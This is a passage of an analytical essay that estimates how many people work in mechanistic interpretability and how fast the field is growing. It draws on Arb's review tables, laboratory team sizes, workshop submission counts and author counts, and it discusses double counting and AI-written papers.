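| Lie and deception detectors | Detect when a model states something it believes is false | 10–50 |
| Learning dynamics | Study how structure forms during training | 10–50 |
| Representation geometry | Look for simple shapes in a model's representations | 10–50 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | Recover what a model knows but doesn't reveal | 20–40 |
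| Model diffing | Find out what further training changed inside a model | 10–30 |
| Causal abstractions | Test whether a model implements a particular algorithm | 10–30 |
| Human inductive biases | Connect the way AI systems learn with the way people do | 4 |
| **Total** | | **384–934** |

The midpoint of the total is 659, which is more than the 604 FTEs McAleese counted in the whole of technical AI safety three months earlier. Arb's figure is higher partly because it looked at individual papers and so found academics who don't work at a safety organisation, and the rest of the difference may be double counting.

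Arb admits that its white-box section "isn't very conceptually clean", and the section leaves out some people who would count under other definitions. Transluce is one of the ten interpretability organisations in McAleese's table, but Arb puts its work, estimated at 15–30 FTEs, under a heading about using AI to solve alignment. Arb also puts monitoring a model's written reasoning, estimated at 10–100 FTEs, in the black-box section, although Google DeepMind's interpretability team now considers such work part of its job. Adding both groups would raise the total to between 409 and 1,064 FTEs.

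### How much double counting

Arb's team describes the relation between agendas, papers and organisations as "messy many-to-many", and deliberately lets people appear in more than one place. Each entry lists some of the people involved, and the fourteen white-box entries contain 125 mentions of 102 different people. Neel Nanda appears in five entries, and Lee Sharkey, Sam Marks and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey each appear in three.

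The FTEs could still be right even though names repeat. If Nanda splits the year evenly among five agendas, each should get a fifth of an FTE, and the total is still one. But whoever filled in each entry would need to know how researchers divide their time, which is hard to learn from public information in two hours. It seems more likely that the team thought of the people it knew to be working on each agenda and counted most of them as one FTE each.

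In that case the sum is too large by a factor of *m*, the average number of agendas per person. The lists of names give *m* = 125/102, or about 1.23. Dividing the totals by different values of *m* gives:

| Agendas per person (*m*) | Low | Midpoint | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no double counting) | 384 | 659 | 934 |
| 1.23 (as in the lists of names) | 313 | 538 | 762 |
| 2 | 192 | 330 | 467 |

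The true value could be higher or lower than 1.23. Well-known researchers supervise or advise on many projects, so they probably appear in more entries than a typical doctoral student. But the lists are incomplete. Max Tegmark co-authored papers in three of the white-box entries, yet he is on none of the fourteen lists. One forum post on deception probes also appears under three agendas.

Being listed also doesn't always mean that someone works in the field. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is on the lists for both pragmatic and "other" interpretability, presumably because of his essay on the urgency of interpretability. David Chalmers, a philosopher who wrote one of the listed papers, is on both lists too.

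Those two entries list the same ten names and the same range of 30–60. Arb's team mentions splitting and merging agendas as they worked, so it looks like they split one entry in two and kept the original estimate for both. If so, the total should be 354–874 before any other correction.

### How wide the range should be

Like McAleese's range for 2022, the range of 384 to 934 is too wide if the errors are independent. Combining the half-widths of the fourteen ranges as before gives about 87, which narrows the range around the midpoint to 572–746. Reverse engineering and activation engineering account for more than half of the remaining variance, so better figures for those two would help a lot. The true range is probably somewhat wider than 572–746, because one team made all the guesses and some of its errors are likely to be shared.

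The midpoint of a range may be too high an estimate. Someone who writes "10–50" often means "a few tens, but I'm not sure" and thinks 45 is less likely than 15. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two ends, is 22 for that range, while the midpoint is 30. Using the geometric mean for every entry lowers the central total from 659 to 589.

A correction to one entry gives a little evidence on this. In 2024 Arb gave 1–10 FTEs to Alex Altair's group, which works on the mathematical theory of agents. Altair replied that the group had averaged 2 FTEs over the year. The ordinary midpoint of 1–10 is 5.5 and the geometric mean is 3.2, so both were too high, but the geometric mean was closer. This is only one small group, and it doesn't work on interpretability.

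Insiders can't always be precise either. In 2023 a researcher working on causal models of agents estimated that the group had 4–8 full-timers, depending on how you count the "slices of time" that doctoral students gave. Gavin adopted the figure. Outsiders are unlikely to do better than this factor of two when they estimate the size of an agenda spread over a dozen universities.

The corrections also show how little checking some entries received. Arb's team asked ten friends to review the whole 2025 draft and about fifty specialists to look at their own areas. Even so, a commenter from the company AE Studio found that three of the papers listed for it had invented titles, though the links led to real work. A listed critique didn't exist, and its web address was a placeholder. The commenter suspected that text from a language model had slipped through, and didn't know how many other sections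 had the same problem. Arb replaced the titles. The mistake is a reason not to assume that someone verified every field in every entry, though it didn't involve FTEs.

### Can three editions give a growth rate?

The total rose from 143 in 2023 to 659 in 2025, but much of the increase comes from changes in how Arb sorted the research. The field therefore can't have grown by 115% a year, doubling every 11 months, as a direct comparison of the totals would suggest.

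Gavin's 2023 list was meant to assign each piece of work to one cluster, while the 2025 edition allows several, so double counting probably increased. Some research was also reclassified as interpretability. In 2024 Arb put work on lie classifiers in a group of methods for preventing deception "besides mechanistic interpretability", but the 2025 edition has lie detectors in the white-box section. Data attribution, with 30–60 FTEs, had no entry of its own in 2023, although some of its researchers had already started by then.

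A fairer comparison uses only the agendas and groups that Arb listed more than once.

| Agenda or group | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 80? | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | no entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering | ~15 and ~20 | 10+? | 20–100 |
| Causal abstractions | ? | 1–10 | 10–30 |
| Concept-based work | ? | 10–100 | 50–100 |
| Timaeus, later all learning dynamics | 10 | 10+? | 10–50 |
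| EleutherAI | ~12, plus volunteers | 6 | no entry |
| Leap | 5 | 1–10 | no entry |

Sparse coding has the most comparable estimates, because Arb defined it in the same words in 2024 and 2025. The estimate went from 10–50 people to 50–100, so the number could have been 50 both times or grown tenfold in a year. Causal abstractions could have stayed at 10 people or grown thirtyfold. The estimates for activation engineering are two years apart, and even if we start from the larger 2023 figure of 20, growth could have been anywhere between zero and 124% a year.

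The growth range for reverse engineering appears narrower. The estimate rose from 80 FTEs in 2023 to 100–200 in 2025, which is growth of 12–58% a year. But the 2023 entry included Anthropic's work with sparse autoencoders, which later moved to sparse coding. Adding sparse coding back in raises the 2025 estimate to 150–300 FTEs and annual growth to 37–94%. Both ranges treat the 80 as exact, even though Gavin put a question mark after it.

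The estimates for most agendas rose, which is some evidence of growth. The exceptions are single organisations, which may have disappeared from the list because Arb stopped giving them separate entries. But the team also searched harder each year. The reviews had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, which Arb explains by saying "we looked harder and the field has grown". If the field had grown by 20% in 2025 and the team had searched no harder than the year before, there would have been about 360 links.

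That 20% is Arb's own figure for the yearly growth of technical AI safety, but Arb doesn't explain where it came from. It is close to the 21% that McAleese had published three months earlier, and Arb may have taken it from there, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement. It also isn't specific to interpretability.

There seems to be no 2026 edition yet. One may still be coming, since the last two came out in December, but a team member who posts as technicalities wrote in the comments on the 2025 edition that they were thinking of making the review "real-time rather than annual". Arb also expects to change the categories again. It would help most with measuring growth if the team first estimated the fourteen 2025 entries again, with the same definitions and about the same effort.

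## Team sizes reported by laboratories, companies and university groups

McAleese and Arb had to guess how many people work at each laboratory, but a few of the people who run the teams have published figures, usually while hiring. Based on those figures, Anthropic's interpretability team appears to have roughly doubled in the year or so before April 2024, and Google DeepMind's wider safety team appears to have grown by almost half each year over about the same period. Growth since then is much harder to determine, because Google DeepMind's July 2026 account of its team gives no headcount, and both companies have reorganised in ways that would change a count even if nobody joined or left.

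### Fifty positions in April 2024

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah and four colleagues estimated that there were "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's own team had 17 people, or about a third of the total. It had hired ten people during 2023, was still hiring, and expected to grow substantially into 2025.

Olah named the field and presumably knew most of the other teams, so his guess deserves more weight than an outsider's. But 33 of the 50 positions were at other organisations, and the estimate appeared in a notice about job openings that didn't list the employers or define who counted.

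Counting full-time "positions" leaves out many people, such as fellows on three-month programmes, EleutherAI volunteers and professors with one student in the field. A doctoral student who works on circuits all week might or might not count. The positions also had to be "focused on this topic", which seems to exclude a safety researcher who trains probes as part of a broader project.

Even as a count of full-time jobs, 50 looks a little low. Arb's 2023 list had about 12 people at EleutherAI, 10 at Timaeus and 5 at Leap. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had at least seven people in early 2025, based on who signed its work. Adding Anthropic's 17 gives 51, without counting anyone at OpenAI, Apollo or any university. Either Arb's guesses for the small organisations were too high, or Olah's group used a narrow definition, perhaps one that excluded Timaeus because it studies training rather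 than finished models.

McAleese's total of 122 interpretability FTEs in September 2025 includes all of Anthropic's safety staff and nobody from Google DeepMind. Comparing it with these 50 positions would therefore give a misleading growth rate for the field, 87% a year.

### Team sizes by date

Google DeepMind's main group working on severe risks from AI is the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment team, which has a mechanistic interpretability subteam. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, from August 2024, the team reported growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. When a reader asked how many people that was, a team member replied that anything from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where you draw the boundaries. The member said that the growth figures used "one specific but arbitrary" boundary and that others would probably have given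 similar growth. All of these boundaries leave out Google DeepMind's work on the safety of current products.

The two growth figures multiply to 1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90, so the team almost doubled in about 20 months. That is growth of 48% a year, or a doubling time of about 21 months. Dividing 30 and 50 by 1.90 gives a team of roughly 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

A similar calculation works for Anthropic, whose team had 17 people in April 2024. If nobody left after the start of 2023, the ten hires made that year mean that the team started with at most seven people. Growing from 7 to 17 in 15 or 16 months means doubling about once a year. But the result is sensitive to small changes in these assumptions. If three people left, the team started with ten and grew by about 50% a year. If nobody left and two of the 17 joined in early 2024, it started with five and grew by about 160% a year.

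| Date | Team | People | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | Anthropic, interpretability | about 7 | calculated from later size and hires |
| Start of 2023 | Google DeepMind, AGI safety | 16–26 | calculated from later size and growth |
| End of 2023 | Google DeepMind, AGI safety | 22–36 | calculated from later size and growth |
| April 2024 | Anthropic, interpretability | 17 | stated by the team |
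| August 2024 | Google DeepMind, AGI safety | 30–50 | stated by a team member |
| Early 2025 | Google DeepMind, interpretability | at least 7 | names on a post |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind, interpretability | at least 8 | names on a post |
| March 2026 | OpenAI, all safety roles | about 200 | outside estimate |

Only two of these rows come from the teams themselves, and only one of those is about interpretability. The OpenAI figure, from Mentat's summary of Olson's column, covers far more than interpretability. The numbers start after 2020, so they don't show how small Olah's group was when it worked at OpenAI that year. For Goodfire, Transluce, Timaeus, EleutherAI and the university groups, we have to rely on McAleese's and Arb's estimates.

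In Google DeepMind's hiring post of February 2025, Rohin Shah, who leads its AGI safety team, said that Anthropic's safety team was probably "substantially larger" than Google DeepMind's. He said OpenAI's had varied drastically in size but was probably about as large as Google DeepMind's before people began to leave. These are a competitor's impressions, though Shah is better placed than most to judge.

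McAleese's figures for both laboratories appear too low. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 full-time-equivalent safety staff in September 2025, but 30 was the bottom of the range the team itself had given a year earlier, when it was growing by more than a third a year. If Anthropic's team was substantially larger than a team of 30 to 50, McAleese's figure of 40 for Anthropic is also hard to believe.

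McAleese's interpretability total of 99 includes 17 people at Anthropic and none at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or EleutherAI. Adding the eight people listed in the table for Google DeepMind makes it 107. The true figure for these organisations is probably higher, since Anthropic planned to keep hiring after it reported 17.

### Counting names on papers

When a laboratory doesn't publish the size of a team, readers can estimate it by counting the people who sign its papers. *Circuits Updates* allows a rare test of this method, because Anthropic stated in the same document that the team had 17 people. The author lists of its nine short posts have 29 entries but only 13 different names, since Olah and Tom Henighan each signed four posts and several others signed two or three. Counting names therefore misses four people, about a quarter of the team.

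That is close to the best case for the method. The posts were informal notes, some on ideas the team never expected to turn into a paper, so people could be named in them for a small amount of work. Counting the names in only one of the nine posts would have given a total of five at most.

For Google DeepMind's interpretability team there is no official size to compare with. The author lists in Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, a page on the website for Arb's 2025 review, still show how much depends on which publication you choose:

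- The team's report on its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, from early 2025, has eight names. One is Shah, who leads the whole safety team, so the count for interpretability is seven.
- *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, also has eight names, and its companion post has the same eight.
- *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper on the safety team's overall plan, has 30 names.

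The last paper lists 30 names, which matches the low end of the safety team's stated range, but those names aren't a list of the team's members. They include only three of the eight people who signed the pragmatic interpretability post, along with Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who was the team's executive sponsor.

Six people signed both the sparse autoencoder report and the pragmatic interpretability post. That overlap gives a rough way of estimating how many people neither list includes. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many in a second catch have marks. If the first list has *n*₁ names, the second has *n*₂, and *m* names are on both, the estimated size of the team is

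N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For Google DeepMind's team this gives 7 × 8 / 6, or about nine people. The method assumes that everyone is equally likely to sign and that nobody joined or left between the two posts, and neither is likely to be true. People who write often are likely to be on both lists, which makes the estimate too low, while joiners and leavers reduce the overlap and make it too high. The estimate also leaves out anyone who never signs, such as an engineer who builds tools. I would read the result only as "probably around ten".

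Counting outside collaborators as staff causes a larger error in the other direction. About ten members of Google DeepMind's safety team do substantial mentoring outside the company, and in the year to February 2025 they supervised about 50 external researchers, who produced about 25 papers. Counting every name on those papers could give a total of 60 people, only ten of whom worked at Google DeepMind. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had estimated that there were about as many full-time mechanistic interpretability positions worldwide as Google DeepMind had outside mentees, though Google DeepMind's post doesn't break the 50 mentees down by subject.

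Many of these collaborators probably do work on interpretability. MATS's profile *Neel Nanda* mentions about 50 people whom Nanda, the interpretability team's leader, has mentored through its fellowship alone. These collaborators belong in a count of the field, weighted by the fraction of a year they worked, but not in a count of Google DeepMind's staff. To exclude them from the staff count, a researcher has to check where each author worked at the time of the research, and fellows who later joined the company are easy to misclassify.

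This method may also be missing a growing number of staff. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team set up a subteam to use model internals in Google's products, starting with Arthur Conmy and one new hire. According to *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied Interpretability*, the new hire would spend about half their time on new research and half on applying existing methods. Some of the work would involve details of Gemini that the company couldn't publish.

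By July 2026 the whole safety team was moving the same way. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) expected an increasing share of the team's effort to go into implementing its research. Members of a team that does more of this work will each author fewer papers, so a count of authors could fall while the team grew. Job titles won't help much either. Farquhar and Shah think of every role as "member of technical staff", with some people closer to engineers and others closer to scientists, so anyone counting only researchers would have to ask what each person does.

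### Reorganisations

In April 2024 Jack Lindsey signed three of the nine posts by Anthropic's interpretability team. By December 2025, the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* listed separate teams at the company for Interpretability, under Olah, and Model Psychiatry, under Lindsey. The review doesn't include the size of either team or where the new one's members came from. But it also lists Lindsey under three interpretability agendas, so a count of the interpretability team would leave out at least one person who still works on interpretability. If several colleagues moved with Lindsey, the split alone could make the team appear to have stopped growing.

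Adding up company teams can also overstate the field's growth, because a researcher who changes employers appears as an addition unless the same count includes the group they left. In 2024, Anthropic recommended a paper on circuits by Sam Marks and five co-authors in a list of work by other groups. The 2025 review includes Marks among Anthropic's safety researchers. His move gave Anthropic an experienced interpretability researcher without adding anyone to the field.

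Some people belong to two teams at once. In 2024, Anthropic started a small working group to design models that would be easier to interpret, and placed it in both the Interpretability team and the Pretraining team, which trains the company's models. Members would sometimes work on projects for either team. Team headcounts must either assign each member to one team or count them twice, and calculating full-time equivalents (FTEs) would require data on how members divide their time.

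Google DeepMind's teams have changed even more. The AGI Safety and Alignment team grew out of two earlier ones, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. In August 2024 it also included Frontier Safety, which tests models for dangerous capabilities and plans the company's response. Two years later, Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Frontier Safety work had expanded and was spread across many teams at Google. Suppose the safety team had 40 people in 2024, and the ten in Frontier Safety then moved to other teams. It could hire ten more people and still report a headcount of 40.

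Shah and Farquhar report that the interpretability team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders. It has since worked on probes, which help to catch misuse of Gemini, and on "model forensics", which investigates whether suspicious behaviour has a sinister cause. The team also built tools that show other safety researchers how their training methods change a model. Shah and Farquhar list a study of how transparent a new kind of language model is under monitoring, but also describe it as relevant to interpretability, so whether its researchers count as interpretability staff depends on how the study is classified.

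Researchers on the safety team can also change subject without changing teams. Shah wrote in 2025 that the team generally didn't assign people to topics. Members could choose a project if they convinced Shah that it was useful and found enough people to join them. The boundary with Gemini Safety, which works on the company's current models, was also loose. So even an accurate staff list for a given day might not show how many people were doing interpretability research.

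Tracking named people and what they work on from year to year would avoid most of these problems. It would show Lindsey as still in the field and Marks as having changed employers. But it would take far more work than reading a team page, and it would still miss people who never publish.

### Safety staff as a share of each company

Arb's 2025 review also compares safety staff with each company's total workforce. The figures are upper limits, and Arb doesn't explain how it arrived at them. I matched them to companies using the other rows of the comparison, because they are listed in a different order from the one in which the review later describes the companies.

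| Company | Safety staff as a share of all staff | Separate interpretability team listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | under 5% | yes |
| Google DeepMind | under 3% | yes |
| OpenAI | under 3% | yes, within Safety Systems |
| Meta | under 2% | no |
| xAI | under 1% | no |

The match is fairly secure for three of the five companies. Anthropic matches the company at 5%, whose leadership puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, as Dario Amodei does. Meta matches the company at 2%, which has no obligations under the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models, because Meta refused to sign it. xAI matches the company at 1%, which accepted only the code's safety chapter. Google DeepMind and OpenAI are harder to tell apart, but they have the same limit, so swapping them would make no difference.

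These percentages don't tell us how many people work on interpretability. In a company of 4,000 people, "under 5%" could mean anything up to 199 safety staff, and interpretability is only one of the 13 safety teams that Arb lists at Anthropic. The safety category is also broad enough to include trust and safety, which deals with misuse by customers. The figures do support the weaker claim that even at the company with the highest limit, at least 19 out of 20 employees work on something other than safety.

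Olson's estimate of 3.4% across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI looks similar to Arb's, but the two differ on OpenAI. For Olson's figure of about 200 safety staff to be under 3% of the company, OpenAI would need more than 6,600 employees. The four companies employ roughly 11,000 people combined, so that would leave only about 4,400 for the other three. It seems more likely that Olson counted some jobs as safety roles that Arb left out. The estimates were also made three months apart, but hiring in that time probably explains less of the difference.

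*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares companies by the share of their published research that concerns safety. Publications are easier to check than staff numbers, but the author warns that the connection between this measure and what we care about is doubtful. For example, a member of Google DeepMind's safety team explained in 2024 that the company usually doesn't publish its work on putting safety methods into practice, because most of it is operational and doesn't make a natural paper. A company could therefore move staff from writing papers to protecting its products and appear to have cut its safety research.

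## Papers, workshop submissions and attendance

Submission counts involve much less guessing than staff counts, because workshop organisers know exactly how many papers they receive. The main workshop on mechanistic interpretability received 143 submissions in 2024 and 801 in 2026, which is growth of more than 140% a year. By comparison, McAleese estimated that the staff of technical AI safety organisations grew by 21% a year.

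The number of researchers almost certainly grew more slowly than the number of submissions. Over the same two years, machine learning conferences grew enormously, the workshop began to accept papers it had previously turned away, and AI tools made it much easier for one person to produce a paper. The submissions are decent evidence that interpretability has become a larger part of machine learning. They are much weaker evidence of the field's size, because 801 submissions could come from about 1,000 authors or almost 3,000.

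### Three editions of one workshop

The one-day Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has run three times, at ICML in July 2024, NeurIPS in December 2025 and ICML in July 2026. The editions are unevenly spaced, so the growth rates below are based on the time between submission deadlines.

| Edition | Deadline | Submissions | Annual growth since the last edition | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
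| ICML 2024 | 29 May 2024 | 143 | | |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 22 August 2025 | 320 | 92% | 13 months |
| ICML 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 801 | 265% | 6 months |

Submissions grew 5.6-fold over the whole period, or 143% a year, doubling about every nine months. Growth seems to have sped up a lot, but the most recent rate comes from two counts less than nine months apart, and much else changed in between.

Counting accepted papers instead of submissions would give a very different growth rate. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) website lists 93 accepted papers, 65% of submissions. In 2026 the conference gave the workshop room for roughly 200 posters. The organisers didn't want to reject good papers for lack of space, so they accepted some as virtual posters. Posters shown in the room only about doubled while submissions grew 5.6-fold, and the difference is mostly due to the size of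 the room.

Attendance is harder to use. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote that the 2025 edition attracted over 600 people. The figure comes from their proposal for another workshop, where a large number would help their case, but it is plausible. NeurIPS (2025) had about 24,500 people on site in San Diego, so about one in forty would have come to the workshop. Many of them were probably just curious. The 2024 edition was open to anyone with a ticket to ICML's workshops, and the organisers welcomed people with no research experience.

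The 600 people at NeurIPS don't represent a new level of interest either. Seven years earlier, in 2018, more than 600 attendees of the NLP conference EMNLP signed up for the first BlackboxNLP workshop. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because some people who sign up don't attend.

### The growth of machine learning as a whole

The number of interpretability papers can grow just because machine learning as a whole is growing, so it makes sense to compare the workshop with its host conference, ICML. The forum thread *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* lists ICML's submission counts from 2021 to 2025, and ICML (2026) reported the latest figure.

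| Year | Submissions to ICML | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,513 | |
| 2022 | 5,630 | 2% |
| 2023 | 6,538 | 16% |
| 2024 | 9,473 | 45% |
| 2025 | 12,107 | 28% |
| 2026 | 24,661 | 104% |

The 2024 figure agrees with ICML (2024), which reported over 2,600 accepted papers and an acceptance rate of 27.5%. The increase from 2025 to 2026 may be slightly too large, because the 2025 figure leaves out papers that the organisers rejected without review. Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure for 2026 of 23,918, which would reduce the increase to 98%.

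Submissions to the workshop grew 5.6-fold between 2024 and 2026, while ICML's grew 2.6-fold. Relative to ICML's, the workshop's submissions therefore grew 2.15-fold, or about 47% a year. The workshop received 15 submissions for every 1,000 that ICML received in 2024, and 32 in 2026.

The 2025 workshop is harder to compare because it was held at NeurIPS, which is larger than ICML. NeurIPS had 21,575 submissions that year, so the workshop received 15 for every 1,000, the same as in 2024. By that measure, interpretability's share didn't grow for more than a year and then doubled in under nine months. If you compare the 2025 workshop with that year's ICML instead, the figure is 26 per 1,000, and the growth looks steady. Comparing 2024 with 2026 avoids the problem because ICML hosted the workshop both times.

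Neu and Paquette (2026) reported in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* that they received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and could accept only 44. At least 60 of the proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in the title. ICML had 30 workshops in 2024, so the number of workshops grew about 1.5-fold while submissions to the conference grew 2.6-fold. If total workshop submissions grew as fast as conference submissions, the average workshop would have received almost 1.8 times as many papers in 2026 as in 2024. Dividing by 1.8 instead of 2.6 would make the workshop's relative growth 3.2-fold.

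Dividing by ICML's growth removes both the growth in the number of machine learning researchers and any increase in how many papers each one submits, so the 47% is not the growth rate of the number of interpretability researchers. If the number of people in machine learning doubled and interpretability kept the same share of them, the number of interpretability researchers would also double, but the division would remove that growth. Some of ICML's growth clearly comes from more people taking part. Its total attendance rose from 9,095 in 2024 to 22,789 in 2026, when in-person tickets sold out for the first time.

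NeurIPS had grown much more slowly before this. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that its submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, an average of 18% a year. So the workshop's submissions grew fastest when the field around it was also growing exceptionally fast.

### Looser rules and repeated papers

The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop has also changed which papers it takes. In 2024 it excluded papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. For 2025 it welcomed papers under review at NeurIPS. For 2026 it went further and invited papers that ICML had already accepted (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026).

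That last change made many more finished papers eligible. For example, ICML had accepted a paper by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak about a week before the workshop's deadline. The paper presents a fast interpretability method for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Xue and Andrzejak could submit it to the 2026 workshop with almost no extra work, which the 2024 rules wouldn't have allowed.

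ICML accepted 6,552 papers in 2026. If 3% of them concerned interpretability and half of those papers' authors also submitted to the workshop, they would account for about 100 of its submissions. Without them the workshop would have received 700, and its growth since 2024 would be 4.9-fold instead of 5.6-fold. Both percentages are guesses, but even if all of those authors had submitted, the workshop would still have grown more than fourfold excluding their submissions, so the new rule can explain part of the increase but far from all of it.

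The workshop is non-archival, meaning that a paper shown there can still appear in a conference or journal later. This suits authors, who get early feedback, but it means that adding up papers from several venues counts the same work repeatedly. A few examples from 2025:

- **"Circuit-Tracer"**, a software library for finding circuits, appeared at the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI) in August and at BlackboxNLP in November.
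- **"Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling"** was a NEMI poster and then a runner-up for the best paper award at NeurIPS.
- **"Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models"** was a NEMI poster and is also on ICML's poster list for a workshop that summer.
- **"Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains"** is on the same ICML list and was at BlackboxNLP too.

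These are only the repeats with identical or nearly identical titles. Authors often rename a paper between versions, so matching by title would miss some repeats.

### Papers written with AI

By 2026 the workshop's organisers suspected that language models had written a noticeable share of what they were reading. Although the organisers are specialists, they sometimes read an abstract three times without understanding its claims. They used software to flag suspicious abstracts and invented references, checked each flagged paper themselves, and rejected 59 of the 801 submissions before review.

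They then ran all the papers and reviews from the three editions through Pangram, a program that splits a text into chunks and estimates whether a language model wrote each one. AI-written text had become much more common since 2024, and it was concentrated in the weaker papers. Over 90% of the papers the workshop chose as spotlights had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged as AI-written, while the rejected papers were the most heavily flagged.

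Pangram detects a style of writing, so its scores don't measure how much of the research a person did. Someone who isn't fluent in English might run careful work through a chatbot and get a high score. Someone else might have an AI agent run every experiment, write up the results by hand, and get a low score. The second case was already possible in 2025. In the November 2025 talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan said that models like Claude and Gemini could do interpretability research when told to, and that the bottleneck had moved to checking their work.

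For counting people, the change in authorship matters more than the style. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, or from about 13 papers to about 190, an almost 15-fold increase. Papers with two or more authors increased 4.7-fold, from about 130 to 610. Without the single-author papers, the doubling time would be about ten and a half months rather than nine.

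Single-author papers also had more AI-written text than average. Some of them are surely good work by independent researchers, and free software and tutorials had been making the field easier to enter since before 2024. But single-author papers are also increasing outside interpretability. At TMLR, a machine learning journal, they rose 13-fold in one year, and the journal limited how many papers each person could submit. An author who writes only single-author papers may now submit two a year, or four if they also review.

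The organisers didn't try to separate AI's effect from the field's natural growth, so we can only test assumptions about how many of the 801 papers would not have been written without AI. If it was a quarter, the remaining 600 would still mean 4.2-fold growth, or doubling about every 11 months. If it was half, growth would be 2.8-fold, hardly more than ICML's own 2.6-fold. But ICML's total also includes papers written with AI, so it would be wrong to compare it with a workshop total that excludes them.

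Counting only accepted papers would remove some of the weak ones, but reviewers have started to use AI too. In 2024 nearly every review read as human-written. By 2026 half of them had at least one flagged chunk, and in 17% every chunk was flagged. The organisers found 24 heavily AI-written papers that had at least one clearly human-written review and one clearly AI-written review. Scores were 1.38 points higher on average in the AI-written reviews. The size of this gap is uncertain with only 24 papers, but if it is real, acceptance will become a weaker filter as more reviewers use AI to write their reviews.

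### BlackboxNLP and the New England workshop

BlackboxNLP has run for much longer than the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop and has grown much more slowly. It received 76 submissions for its first edition in 2018, according to the preface to the proceedings, and 99 for its eighth (BlackboxNLP, 2025). That is growth of under 4% a year, and at that rate submissions would take about 18 years to double.

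Interpretability research in NLP surely grew faster than that. In 2018 BlackboxNLP was one of the few obvious places to send such a paper. Wiegreffe (2024) dates the first interpretability track at a main NLP conference to July 2020, and since then researchers have been able to send their best work there, and later to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop as well. By 2025 BlackboxNLP listed mechanistic interpretability first among its topics, so the two workshops now compete for some of the same papers.

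Some of the newer workshop's 801 submissions probably came from people who would once have sent them to BlackboxNLP and so weren't new to interpretability. But there are too few such submissions to explain much of the workshop's growth. Even without 200 of its submissions, twice as many as BlackboxNLP received in 2025, the newer workshop would still have grown more than fourfold.

NEMI is a regional meeting whose published schedules name the presenters. NEMI (2024) had 21 posters and NEMI (2025) had 75, about three and a half times as many. Twenty-two people presented posters in 2024, and six of them presented again in 2025. Of the 78 people who presented posters in 2025, 72 hadn't shown one the year before.

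Not all of the nine in ten presenters who weren't returning were new to the field. Two of the 72, Dana Arad and Gabriele Sarti, were organising BlackboxNLP that year. The 16 earlier presenters who didn't return may not have left the field either. A student may have had nothing new to show that summer, or let a co-author present. A poster with nearly the same title as 2024's "Showing vs. Telling in LLMs" appeared in 2025 under a different presenter's name.

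### Papers from the AI companies

Workshops mostly attract academics, students and independent researchers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) instead covers safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes papers from the companies' websites, plus those on a preprint server whose first author worked at one of the three, with each paper placed in the one category that fits best.

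Of the 80 papers, 19 (24%) were about mechanistic interpretability. Only improving human feedback had more, with 31. In McAleese's table, a fifth of technical safety staff work at interpretability organisations. The two shares are close, but this is mostly coincidence, since the table covers many more organisations.

Three of the largest AI companies published 19 papers in 31 months, or about seven a year. The workshop received about 20 times that many submissions (143) at a single deadline in the same period. The difference in the number of people was smaller, though. Anthropic alone had 17 people on its interpretability team by April 2024. Its researchers also published many results as informal notes, which Delaney and colleagues left out because they counted only papers. A company paper can take several people a year, while one person was first author on six submissions to the 2026 workshop.

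The 24% share may also overstate how much of companies' safety effort goes into interpretability, because they may publish most of their interpretability work and hold back other safety work. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies have little reason to keep interpretability research secret, whereas a paper on defending models against attack could help attackers. The figure is also a single total for the whole period, so it doesn't show whether the share was rising.

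### From 801 submissions to a number of people

Based on the organisers' figures on repeat authors, the 2026 submissions had between about 675 and 725 different first authors. About 19% of submissions, or 152, came from people who were first author on more than one. The other 649 each had a different first author. The first group included 76 people if each had exactly two submissions, or about 25 if each had six.

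The same calculation for 2024, when 6% of submissions came from repeat first authors, gives about 137 people. The number of first authors therefore grew about fivefold in two years, a little less than submissions did. This is the best estimate here of growth in the number of people. It removes the effect of prolific authors, but not of looser rules or of newcomers who could write a paper only because of AI.

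Counting the other authors takes two more assumptions. About 190 of the 801 submissions had one author, and about 610 had more. If the second group had *a* authors each on average, and the average person was on *r* submissions, the number of different people is

N = (190 + 610*a*) / *r*

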